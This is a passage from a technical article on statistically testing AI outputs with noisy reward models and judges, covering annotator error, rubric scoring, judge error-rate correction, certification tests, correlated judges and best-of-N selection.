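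In one special case, the score does separate good from bad. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on training language models from human feedback, describes mathematics datasets that automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For such a pair, the likelihood ratio between "A is the correct one" and "B is the correct one" is

[p₁(A) · p₀(B)] / [p₁(B) · p₀(A)] = L(A) / L(B).

An ideal reward model's score would then be log L plus a constant, which is what the lemma requires for ranking solutions to the same problem.

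The constant matters when a developer compares outputs across prompts. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves the differences unchanged, so comparisons within prompts can't determine the constant's correct value. Suppose good outputs score 3 and bad ones score 1 on the first prompt, while good outputs score −1 and bad ones score −3 on the second. The model ranks every pair within each prompt correctly, but a threshold of zero passes the bad outputs on the first prompt and rejects the good ones on the second.

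*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also argues that relative scores make it hard to set a trusted acceptance threshold. Its reward model instead assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, and people label some training outputs as good, normal or bad to tie the scale to absolute quality. Adding these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on the model's size. But accuracy in ranking outputs doesn't measure how many bad ones would pass a fixed threshold.

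Tong and colleagues' method can also set a threshold for a Bradley-Terry score, but its guarantee applies to the average over prompts. For example, if one topic accounts for 10% of the bad outputs, a scorer that passes half of those and no other bad outputs still meets a 5% limit.

A single score also can't represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose that two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these preferences, each difference in score would have to be log 2, but the three differences must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three outputs the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. Lambert notes that preferences can be circular when the choices are complex, and that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else into one number.

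### When annotators make mistakes

Random mistakes do surprisingly little damage to the ranking. Suppose that a share p of annotators truly prefer A, and that each label flips with probability ε. The share of labels favoring A is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

so p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). As long as ε is below one half, p′ is on the same side of one half as p, and the ranking of the pair survives. The difference in score shrinks, though. If 90% truly prefer A and 20% of labels flip, 74% of the labels favor A and the difference falls from 2.2 to 1.05. Close pairs then need about 2.8 times as many labels for the same reliability.

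Mistakes that favor one kind of output can reverse the ranking. Suppose that A is short and B is long, and that 70% of annotators would prefer A if they read carefully. If 40% of that group choose B anyway because it looks more thorough, and the other annotators make no mistakes, only 42% of the labels favor A. Collecting more labels then makes the reward model more likely to rank B above A. The same happens on a topic where most annotators share a misconception.

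Even careful annotators disagree, and most datasets contain only one label per pair. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating the true share of annotators who prefer one response to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take up to 97 labels for one pair. They propose training a first reward model and then keeping only the pairs whose scores differ most. To check this, they asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It gave the same verdict all 12 times for fewer than 40% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest score differences, compared with more than half in the fifth with the largest. In the latter group, it agreed with the original label 83% of the time.

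Reward models trained on the filtered pairs predicted their own accuracy better and led to better language models. But the filter relies on the first reward model's scores. If that model favors long outputs, pairs that differ greatly in length will have large score differences, and the filter will keep them.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets:

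| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A label can look suspicious because people really disagree, so these figures are not error rates. Still, they vary too widely for one noise rate to suit every dataset.

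Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, drops suspicious labels during training. It compares each labeled response with the model's current predictions for responses of similar meaning. Labels that disagree with those predictions match poorly, and the method drops the share that matches worst. The best share to drop is roughly the noise rate, which the developer has to estimate. Like clipping a likelihood ratio, this limits the damage from a few bad observations.

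The tests of SelectiveRM used ratings of single responses, reduced to two classes, rather than pairs. Some training labels were flipped in the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels, but the test labels were left unchanged. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM had a mean squared error of .057, compared with .089 for ordinary training and .062 for the best of 15 other methods. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the best alternative was only .001. On HelpSteer, it had the lowest error, but its scores explained only 31% of the variation in the test labels.

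The method also improved a language model trained on the scores, raising Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on the HarmBench test from .727 to .745. But SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with those of similar responses more often than wrong labels do, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that systematic noise could violate this. If the labels consistently favor long answers, for example, the method might keep the biased labels and drop the correct ones.

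### Combining noisy grades on a rubric

Some developers replace one overall comparison with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and ask a judge whether the output meets each one. The usual reward is the total number of points for the criteria met. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the grades as evidence about a hidden quality z instead. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it allows some questions to be harder or more informative than others. An output of quality z meets a criterion with probability

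P = F(a(z − b)),

where b is the criterion's difficulty, a measures how sharply it separates good outputs from bad ones, and F is an S-shaped curve.

If F is the logistic curve and the grades are independent given z, the log-likelihood ratio between a higher quality z₁ and a lower quality z₀ is

(z₁ − z₀) · Σ aⱼGⱼ + a constant,

where Gⱼ is 1 if the output meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The most powerful test therefore adds up the criteria met, weighted by how informative each one is. Counting points is optimal if the points are proportional to these weights.

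The logistic curve also limits the effect of one surprising grade. The pull of a grade on the estimated quality is a(G − P), which cannot exceed a in size. If F is the cumulative normal curve instead, the pull has no limit. Take a criterion with a = 1 and an output whose quality is 3 units above the difficulty, so it should almost certainly pass. A failing grade pulls the estimate down by 0.95 with the logistic curve and 3.3 with the normal curve. At 6 units above, the pulls are 1.0 and 6.2.

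Yazdani and colleagues chose the normal curve despite this, because it gives more credit for meeting harder criteria. With the logistic curve and equally informative criteria, any two outputs that meet the same number of criteria tie. The normal curve separated 83% of such ties on medical prompts and 39% on science prompts. With the normal curve, however, a judge's mistake on a very easy or very hard criterion can have a large effect.

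To test how noise affects the rewards, they changed some of the judge's grades at a noise level of 20% and compared the resulting training signal with the one from clean grades. When the errors fell on 30% of the criteria, a version of their method was 5.1 points closer to the clean signal than the plain share of criteria met. The plain share was 0.8 points closer when errors were spread evenly over all criteria, and 1.2 points closer when the judge was too lenient with longer responses. The clean signal came from the plain share, which gave the plain share some advantage in these comparisons.

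The result for longer responses arises because the judge's leniency toward them raises many grades together, just as real quality would. By contrast, a criterion that the judge grades badly disagrees with the other criteria, so the model can learn to give it less weight.

Averaged over four datasets, the share of criteria Qwen3.5-4B met was 1.7 percentage points higher after training on these rewards than after training on point totals. For two other language models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gain may not be reliable.

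### Template, noise and null in output scoring

The most obvious template for an AI output is a reference answer, but the differences between the two don't behave like image noise. A patch usually stays recognizable despite many small pixel errors, whereas adding the word "not" can make a correct answer wrong. A correct answer can also share hardly any words with the reference. The contrast-invariant GLR can describe all the harmless changes to a template with two numbers, α and β, but no short formula describes all the harmless ways to rewrite an answer.

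Rubric grades fit the analogy better. Each criterion corresponds to a pixel, the template is the set of grades that an acceptable output should get, and the noise is the judge's error. Suppose that acceptable outputs meet each of ten criteria 90% of the time and unacceptable ones meet each 60% of the time. If the grades are independent, an output that meets nine of the criteria has a likelihood ratio of about 9.6 in favor of "acceptable", and one that meets all ten has a ratio of about 58. But if the judge bases all ten grades on one overall impression, ten passes provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio is only 1.5. Whitening could correct for such dependence in images, where astronomers can measure the covariance of the noise. A developer would need many outputs of known quality to measure the covariance of a judge's errors.

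The remaining choice is which hypothesis to treat as the null. In discussing cancer diagnosis, Tong and colleagues take the null to be that the patient has cancer, so their method limits missed cancers. Scott and Nowak also discuss cancer diagnosis but take the null to be that the patient is healthy, so their method limits unnecessary treatment, although they note that a user can switch the two.

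In the image-matching papers, the null is a match, and the equivalent for AI outputs is "this output is acceptable". Heng and Soh make a similar choice with "this label is correct". Suppose that the scores of good and bad outputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the results are:

| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | Null "acceptable": bad outputs that pass | Null "unacceptable": good outputs that pass |
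|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 99.1% |

If the null hypothesis is "acceptable", the test accepts an output when the evidence against it is weak, as in image matching. Someone who filters outputs for safety would normally make "unacceptable" the null, even though a weak scorer then rejects most of the good outputs. Both choices use the same score and ROC curve, so reversing the hypotheses changes only the threshold.

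A developer can also use both thresholds, passing outputs that score above the higher one, failing those that score below the lower one, and sending the rest to a person. At a distance of two standard deviations, the person reviews 31% of each group, good and bad, while 5% of bad outputs pass automatically and 5% of good ones fail automatically.

However, "unacceptable" covers many kinds of output, and the 5% limit applies to the mixture of kinds in the held-out sample. If invented citations make up 5% of the bad outputs in the sample, a scorer can pass all of them and still meet the limit, provided it rejects every other bad output. To limit each kind separately, the developer has to know the kinds in advance and collect at least 59 held-out examples of each.

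## Testing with a judge whose error rates are measured

Nobody has a formula for a judge's mistakes, but a developer can describe the errors of a pass/fail judge with two rates, how often it passes bad outputs and how often it fails good ones. The developer can measure both rates by asking people to label some of the same outputs, then use them to test a claim about a whole model, such as that fewer than 10% of its outputs are bad.

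### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Medical researchers met this problem first. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and explained how to correct the estimate.

The same correction works for AI outputs. Let f be the failure rate, meaning the true share of bad outputs, and let FA and FR be the judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. The judge flags a bad output with probability 1 − FA and a good one with probability FR, so

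flag rate = f(1 − FA) + (1 − f)FR = FR + J·f,

where J = 1 − FA − FR. Solving for f gives

f = (flag rate − FR) / J.

If a judge wrongly flags 10% of good outputs, misses 10% of bad ones, and flags 18% of outputs overall, the true failure rate is (0.18 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 10%.

The correction is only as accurate as the measured error rates. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to a health survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the separate study that measured the test's errors, which included only 32 people without HIV. One of them tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%.

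*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language-model judges. In the paper's example, a judge with a false-acceptance rate of 30% and a false-rejection rate of 10% overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if higher. In simulations with 200 human labels, the corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled out.

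### The "Noisy but Valid" test

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this correction into a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at least τ, the highest rate the developer will tolerate. Rejecting the null certifies that the rate is below τ, so a false alarm means certifying a model that fails too often. The paper counts a flagged failure as a positive, so its "true positive rate" is 1 − FA and its "false positive rate" is FR.

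The test has five steps:

1. People label a sample of outputs and find m₁ bad ones and m₀ good ones. The judge grades the same outputs, which gives estimates of FA and FR.
2. The judge grades n other outputs, and the developer records the share it flags.
3. The developer calculates t = FR + J·τ, the flag rate to expect from a model that fails exactly as often as the limit allows.
4. The developer subtracts a safety margin from t to get the threshold c. For a 5% false-alarm rate,

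   c = t − 1.645 · √[t(1 − t)/n + τ²·FA(1 − FA)/m₁ + (1 − τ)²·FR(1 − FR)/m₀].

5. The model passes if its flag rate is below c.

The term with n allows for chance variation in the judged outputs, and the terms with m₁ and m₀ allow for errors in the estimates of FA and FR.

If the developer knew FA and FR exactly, those last two terms would disappear and the Neyman-Pearson lemma would apply. For independent outputs, the number of flags follows a binomial distribution, and fewer flags always mean a higher likelihood ratio in favor of a lower failure rate. Comparing the number of flags with a threshold is therefore the most powerful test that uses only the judge's verdicts, whatever the model's true failure rate. So the lemma's optimality can carry over to a noisy judge if the judge's error rates are known. When the developer has to estimate them, the test still limits false alarms but is no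 longer the most powerful.

The limit on false alarms also requires correct human labels, a judge that does better than chance, and labeled and judged outputs that are drawn independently from the same source. Feng and colleagues warn against choosing a judge using the same labels that are later used to measure its errors, because the chosen judge's error rates will tend to look lower than they are.

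Feng and colleagues describe the limit as holding for finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. This error can matter when there are few labeled failures. Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad outputs and never fails a good one, and people have labeled only 20 failures. The judge has a 12% chance of catching all 20, which would make both the estimate of FA and its part of the safety margin zero. With τ at 10% and 10,000 judged outputs, the test then certifies a model whose failure rate is exactly τ about 13% of the time, not 5%. They acknowledge that their normal approximation can be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial bounds instead.

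### A worked example

Suppose a developer tolerates a failure rate of 10%. People have labeled 500 outputs, including 50 failures, and the judge misgraded 10% of the failures and 10% of the good outputs. The judge then grades 10,000 more outputs.

A model at the limit would have a flag rate of .10 + .8 × .10 = .18. The three terms under the square root are .000015, .000018 and .000162, so the safety margin is .023 and the flag rate must be below .157. By Rogan and Gladen's formula, a flag rate of .157 corresponds to a true failure rate of about 7.1%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, this cutoff would be about 9.2%. Feng and colleagues call this kind of loss the "oracle gap".

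The developer could instead use the 500 human labels to count the model's failures directly. The model would then pass if people found a failure rate below about 7.8%, so using this judge makes certification harder, even though it grades 10,000 outputs. A model whose true failure rate is 6% would pass the direct test about 95% of the time and the judge-based test about 74% of the time.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-rejection rate. Because 90% of the outputs are good, a one-percentage-point error in that rate changes the expected flag rate by 0.9 points, as much as a 1.1-point change in the true failure rate would. Grading more outputs hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would raise the limit only from 7.1% to 7.2%.

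Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be to beat human labels alone, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If half the outputs are bad, both its error rates must be below about 15%. If 10% are bad, as in the example, both must be below about 7%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

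Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested small language models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered prompts from the SafeRLHF safety dataset. The judges were Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. False alarms stayed near or below the 5% limit. The test certified acceptable models considerably more often than human labels alone when the judge was good, and less often when it was poor. It never certified them as often as the test with known error rates did.

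### Making fuller use of the human labels

The "Noisy but Valid" test uses the human labels to measure the judge's errors but ignores how many failures people found. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. Its later version, PPI++, estimates the failure rate as

human failure rate + λ · (flag rate on the judged outputs − flag rate on the labeled outputs).

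Setting λ to 1 gives the original PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, so with enough data a poor judge can't make the estimate worse than one based on human labels alone.

The table shows the highest failure rate that each method would certify in the example, for judges of different quality:

| Judge's error rate each way | Human labels only | "Noisy but Valid" | PPI | PPI++ | Known error rates |
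|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 8.8% |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering is general. In large samples, PPI always has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve from the same data. The paper also compares the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with 40 to 50 labels for each pair of models. The 90% confidence intervals for a model's win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1, were about 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, so the widest was almost uninformative.

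PPI++ loses its advantage if the labeled outputs come from a source with a different failure rate than the model under test. Suppose people labeled outputs from an older model that failed 10% of the time, and the new model fails 20% of the time. If the judge still errs 10% each way, it flags 26% of the new outputs. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer, 20%, while PPI gives 18% and PPI++ about 14%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. A developer with fresh labels for the model under test should generally use PPI++, but one who has to reuse old labels has a reason to accept Rogan-Gladen's wider margin.

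### Choosing which outputs people check

Human labels can be more informative if people check the outputs that matter most. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure called SCALE that chooses these outputs during the test. SCALE distinguishes between two specific rates, such as failure rates of 5% and 10%, so each hypothesis is simple and the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies directly.

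Ham and colleagues use the lemma to find the minimum number of outputs needed. For each sample size, they take the most powerful test based on perfect labels and check whether it keeps both kinds of error within their limits. No procedure with noisier information could meet those limits with fewer outputs. Distinguishing 5% from 10% with a 5% limit on each error takes at least about 290 outputs.

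For each output, SCALE can use the AI judge, a person, or the judge followed by a person. It multiplies the likelihood ratios as the results come in, and stops when the product is high or low enough. If the outputs run out first, it applies a test that the developer fixed in advance.

This saves money, as a calculation shows for a judge that flags 10% of good outputs and passes 10% of bad ones. Measured by KL divergence, one verdict from this judge provides about a third as much evidence about the failure rate as one human label. Once the judge has graded the outputs, a human check of a flagged output provides 25 to 30 times as much further evidence as a check of a passed one. The judge is often wrong about the outputs it flags but almost never about those it passes, so checking a passed output rarely reveals anything new.

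In Ham and colleagues' simulations, SCALE cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the judge, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. The basic version requires the judge's exact error rates. Another version estimates them from a pilot sample graded by both people and the judge, and allows for errors in the estimates.

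### Checking the people who provide the labels

All these methods treat human labels as correct. If people mislabel 5% of outputs at random and the true failure rate is 10%, about a third of the outputs they label as bad are actually good. A judge that passes 10% of bad outputs will then appear to pass 36%. In the worked example, this makes the test too strict. But if people and the judge miss the same failures, the measured false-acceptance rate is too low, and the test can certify a model that it should reject.

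*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to test the annotators themselves. In its model, an annotator comparing two responses chooses carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. The null hypothesis is that η is at most some unacceptable level, such as 80%, and the alternative is that η is at least some target level, such as 95%.

One approach is to compare the annotator's choices with an expert's. Each pair matches with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how closely a careful annotator's preferences agree with the expert's on average. If c is known and positive, the likelihood ratio rises with the number of matches, so the most powerful test based on agreement compares that number with a threshold. If c is unknown, a low number of matches could mean that the annotator is careless or has different tastes from the expert.

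Even the most powerful test can need a lot of data. If careful annotators agree with the expert on 75% of pairs, an annotator who is careful 95% of the time will agree on about 74%, and one who is careful 80% of the time will agree on 70%. Telling these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of each kind of error takes about 1,550 expert labels.

Liu and colleagues instead suggest giving the annotator some pairs twice. If a careful annotator repeats the same choice 95% of the time, about 220 repeated pairs are enough. This approach assumes that careless annotators choose at random, so an annotator who always picks the longer response without reading it would be perfectly consistent and pass.

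### Judges that share mistakes

Asking the same judge to grade an output again has the same weakness, because the judge may repeat its mistake. Developers therefore often combine several judges, hoping they will make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main experiment, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was .391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth then gives

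k / (1 + (k − 1) × .391) = 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.2.

Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The nine judges' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and an expected rate of about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Different prompts and more random sampling made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Errors were almost as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one.

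Some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous items rather than real mistakes, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. They were worth 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might share fewer errors.

The "Noisy but Valid" test remains valid when judges share errors if the developer treats the panel's majority verdict as the verdict of one judge and measures that verdict's error rates. Shared errors would invalidate a calculation that multiplies the judges' likelihood ratios, because it assumes the judges err independently. If nine independent judges each err 10% of the time and all pass an output, the likelihood ratio in favor of "good" is 9⁹, or about 390 million, compared with 81 for two such judges.

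A judge's errors can also be correlated across outputs, for example when it misunderstands a prompt and wrongly fails several good answers to it. Suppose that the 450 good outputs in the worked example came from only 50 prompts, and that errors on answers to the same prompt had a correlation of .2. The measured false-rejection rate would be much less reliable than the formula implies, and a model exactly at the 10% limit would pass about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

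### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to outputs drawn the same way as the labeled sample. The Rogan-Gladen correction tolerates a change in the failure rate, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and these can differ greatly depending on which model's outputs are being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well the judge Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions. J was .38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only .09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, so its verdicts on Gemma's answers carried hardly any information. Using one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison, and in one case it produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

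Certification can have the same problem. Suppose the judge in the worked example passes 30% of a new model's bad outputs instead of 10%, perhaps because the new model's mistakes are more convincing. If the developer keeps using the old error rates, a new model that fails 10% of the time will be certified about 42% of the time. The labelled outputs should therefore come from the model under test, and further training can make the labels out of date.

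Even when every assumption holds, the certificate covers only the average failure rate, so a model can qualify despite failing on most questions about one topic. Similarly, a scorer can meet its limit while passing one kind of bad output. The certificate is also of little use for judging a particular output, because when failures are rare, most of the outputs the judge flags can still be good. The test produces a single decision about the model, unlike an image-matching test, which produces one for each patch.

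## Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates

Developers often use scores to choose an answer rather than to certify a model. In a procedure called best-of-N, they draw N candidate answers to one prompt, score them all and return the highest-scoring one. This procedure has no threshold and no fixed false-acceptance rate, and the winning score becomes more extreme as N grows.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such selection affects quality. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained proxy reward models to imitate it. As they selected more strongly by a proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

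They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary outputs. For best-of-N without ties, this is log N − (N − 1)/N, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises it only from 1.4 to 5.9. The gold score under best-of-N was close to d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the results. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

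*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. For a proxy trained on M comparisons and a divergence of K, performance grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K). Stronger selection stops helping once K reaches the order of log M, and squaring the number of comparisons only doubles that limit. The formula fitted proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters well, but it can't predict when selection does harm, because the predicted performance levels off rather than falling.

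### What the ROC curve predicts

These are curves fitted to experiments. When every answer is either correct or wrong, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show that accuracy follows exactly from the scorer's ROC curve. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability π, and a threshold on the score accepts a share T of correct answers and a share F of wrong ones. Rejection sampling draws candidates until one passes the threshold. Its accuracy is

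πT / [πT + (1 − π)F],

and it needs 1 / [πT + (1 − π)F] candidates on average.

For best-of-N, let ψ(F) be the probability that a random candidate scores below the threshold whose false-acceptance rate is F:

ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)).

Best-of-N fails when one candidate is wrong and the other N − 1 all score lower. If the threshold sits exactly at a wrong candidate's score, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the accuracy is

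1 − N(1 − π) · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

Nothing else about the model or the scorer affects accuracy. As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit, πk / (πk + 1 − π), where k is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, which is the likelihood ratio at the highest scores. If some threshold accepts some correct answers and no wrong ones, the limit is 100%.

The five-outcome example from the discussion of the lemma shows the difference between the methods. Here the outcomes are scores from 1 to 5, and 10% of candidates are correct. A score of 5 goes to 30% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones, and a score of 4 goes to 20% of correct candidates and 4% of wrong ones.

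| Method | Average number of candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One random candidate | 1 | 10% |
| Best-of-N | 11 | 44% |
| Rejection sampling, accepting 4 or 5 | 10.5 | 53% |
| Best-of-N | 26 | 61% |
| Rejection sampling, accepting only 5 | 25.6 | 77% |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 76% |

A candidate with the highest possible score, 5, is correct 77% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates, provided the ROC curve is concave. Best-of-N keeps drawing candidates after it has found a 5, and accepts a lower score when none of the N candidates scores 5. But rejection sampling takes an unpredictable amount of time and is harder to run in parallel.

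If the ROC curve is concave, best-of-N never becomes less accurate as N grows. Otherwise, some high scores are weaker evidence of correctness than lower ones, and accuracy can fall.

Accuracy with few candidates can't predict accuracy with many, because the two depend on different parts of the curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any scorer whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any chosen N, there are two other scorers with almost the same accuracy up to N candidates. Beyond that, one eventually reaches 100% and the other falls to zero. In the example, suppose one wrong answer in 10,000 has a feature that raises its score to 6. Fewer than 1% of batches of 100 contain such an answer, so a developer testing best-of-100 would hardly notice. A batch of 100,000 almost certainly contains one, and best-of-N then returns it.

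Dorner and colleagues checked the formulas on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH500, using Qwen3 and Llama models to write and score the answers. For each of a few questions, they scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curves and predicted the accuracy of both methods. The predictions were very close to the accuracy of simulated selection, but the simulation used the same 1,000 answers as the estimated curves, so the fit is weak evidence of how well the method would predict results on fresh data. On one question, several verifiers gave nearly equal accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. Across all of GSM8K, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters did equally well at small budgets, but their accuracy differed at larger ones.

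### Why the highest scores matter most

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the same problem for any measure of true quality, not only right and wrong. They write Q(u) for the average true quality of outputs at quantile u of the scores, so Q(0.99) describes outputs that outscore 99% of the others. The highest of N random quantiles has density N·u^(N−1), so the average quality of the winner is

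V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

At N = 64, the winner scores above the 98.9th percentile half the time. The reward model's behavior in that range barely affects benchmarks that average over all scores. But a defect confined to the top 0.01% of scores can change V by at most N × 0.0001 of the full range of quality, so it has little effect until N reaches the thousands.

Adding one candidate changes the average quality by

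V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u).

The factor u^N is the probability that the first N candidates all rank below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new one ranks above it. The new candidate changes the result only if it beats the old winner, and the change is then the difference in Q between the two. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that V can start to fall only if Q does, and that V never has more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, a developer can stop at the first N where another candidate no longer helps.

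### Gaussian, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and quality has a maximum. If quality is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad), the likelihood ratio in favor of "good" at score s is f(s − 1)/f(s), where f is the density of the error. A very high score requires a large error whether the output is good or bad, and the ratio depends on how much less likely an error of s is than an error of s − 1.

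| Error distribution (scale 1) | Ratio at a score of 2 | At 5 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.5 | 90 | 290 million |
| Laplace | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Cauchy | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

With Gaussian errors, a higher score is always better evidence of quality, and best-of-N keeps improving toward the maximum quality as N grows. The improvement is slow because the error in the winning score grows only with the square root of log N.

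The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so each extra unit of error is less likely by the same factor, however large the error already is. All scores above 1 are therefore equally strong evidence that an output is good, and choosing from more candidates eventually stops improving the result. If half the outputs are good, the chance that the chosen one is good levels off at 73%.

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, as Cauchy errors are, a bad output is almost as likely as a good one to get a very high score. Detectors for Cauchy noise in images reduce the weight of extreme pixels for this reason, but best-of-N selects the candidate with the highest score. As N grows, the average quality of the selected output improves at first, then returns to that of a random candidate.

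Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors eventually causes this decline, because those errors come to account for nearly all the extreme scores. A smaller share only postpones the decline, so no test up to a given N can rule out a decline at larger N.

Gui and colleagues ran simulations with N up to 512, varying the tail of the error distribution and the correlation between score and quality. Quality never declined with Gaussian or Laplace errors. With Student's t errors, whose tails are heavier when they have fewer degrees of freedom, quality clearly declined at every correlation when there were six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30, quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theory predicts an eventual fall.

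A higher correlation delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss of quality from about 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

### When wrong answers have a wider spread

Even Gaussian errors can make best-of-N fail if they are larger for bad outputs than for good ones. Suppose that correct answers score as a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, while wrong ones have mean 0 and variance 4. A correct answer outscores a wrong one 67% of the time, so the scorer looks useful. The likelihood ratio for correctness is

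L(s) = 2 · exp[s²/8 − (s − 1)²/2].

The likelihood ratio of correct to wrong answers is about 2.3 at a score of 1 and peaks at 2.36 at a score of 4/3. It falls to 0.16 at a score of 4 because wrong answers score that high much more often than correct ones.

The Neyman-Pearson test therefore accepts a middle band of scores and rejects those on either side. At a false-acceptance rate of 5%, the band runs from about 1.18 to 1.49 and contains 12% of correct answers. A test that accepts the highest scores at the same false-acceptance rate has a threshold of 3.29, which only 1.1% of correct answers exceed.

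If half the candidates are correct, best-of-N gives:

| Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 16 | 40% |
| 64 | 16% |

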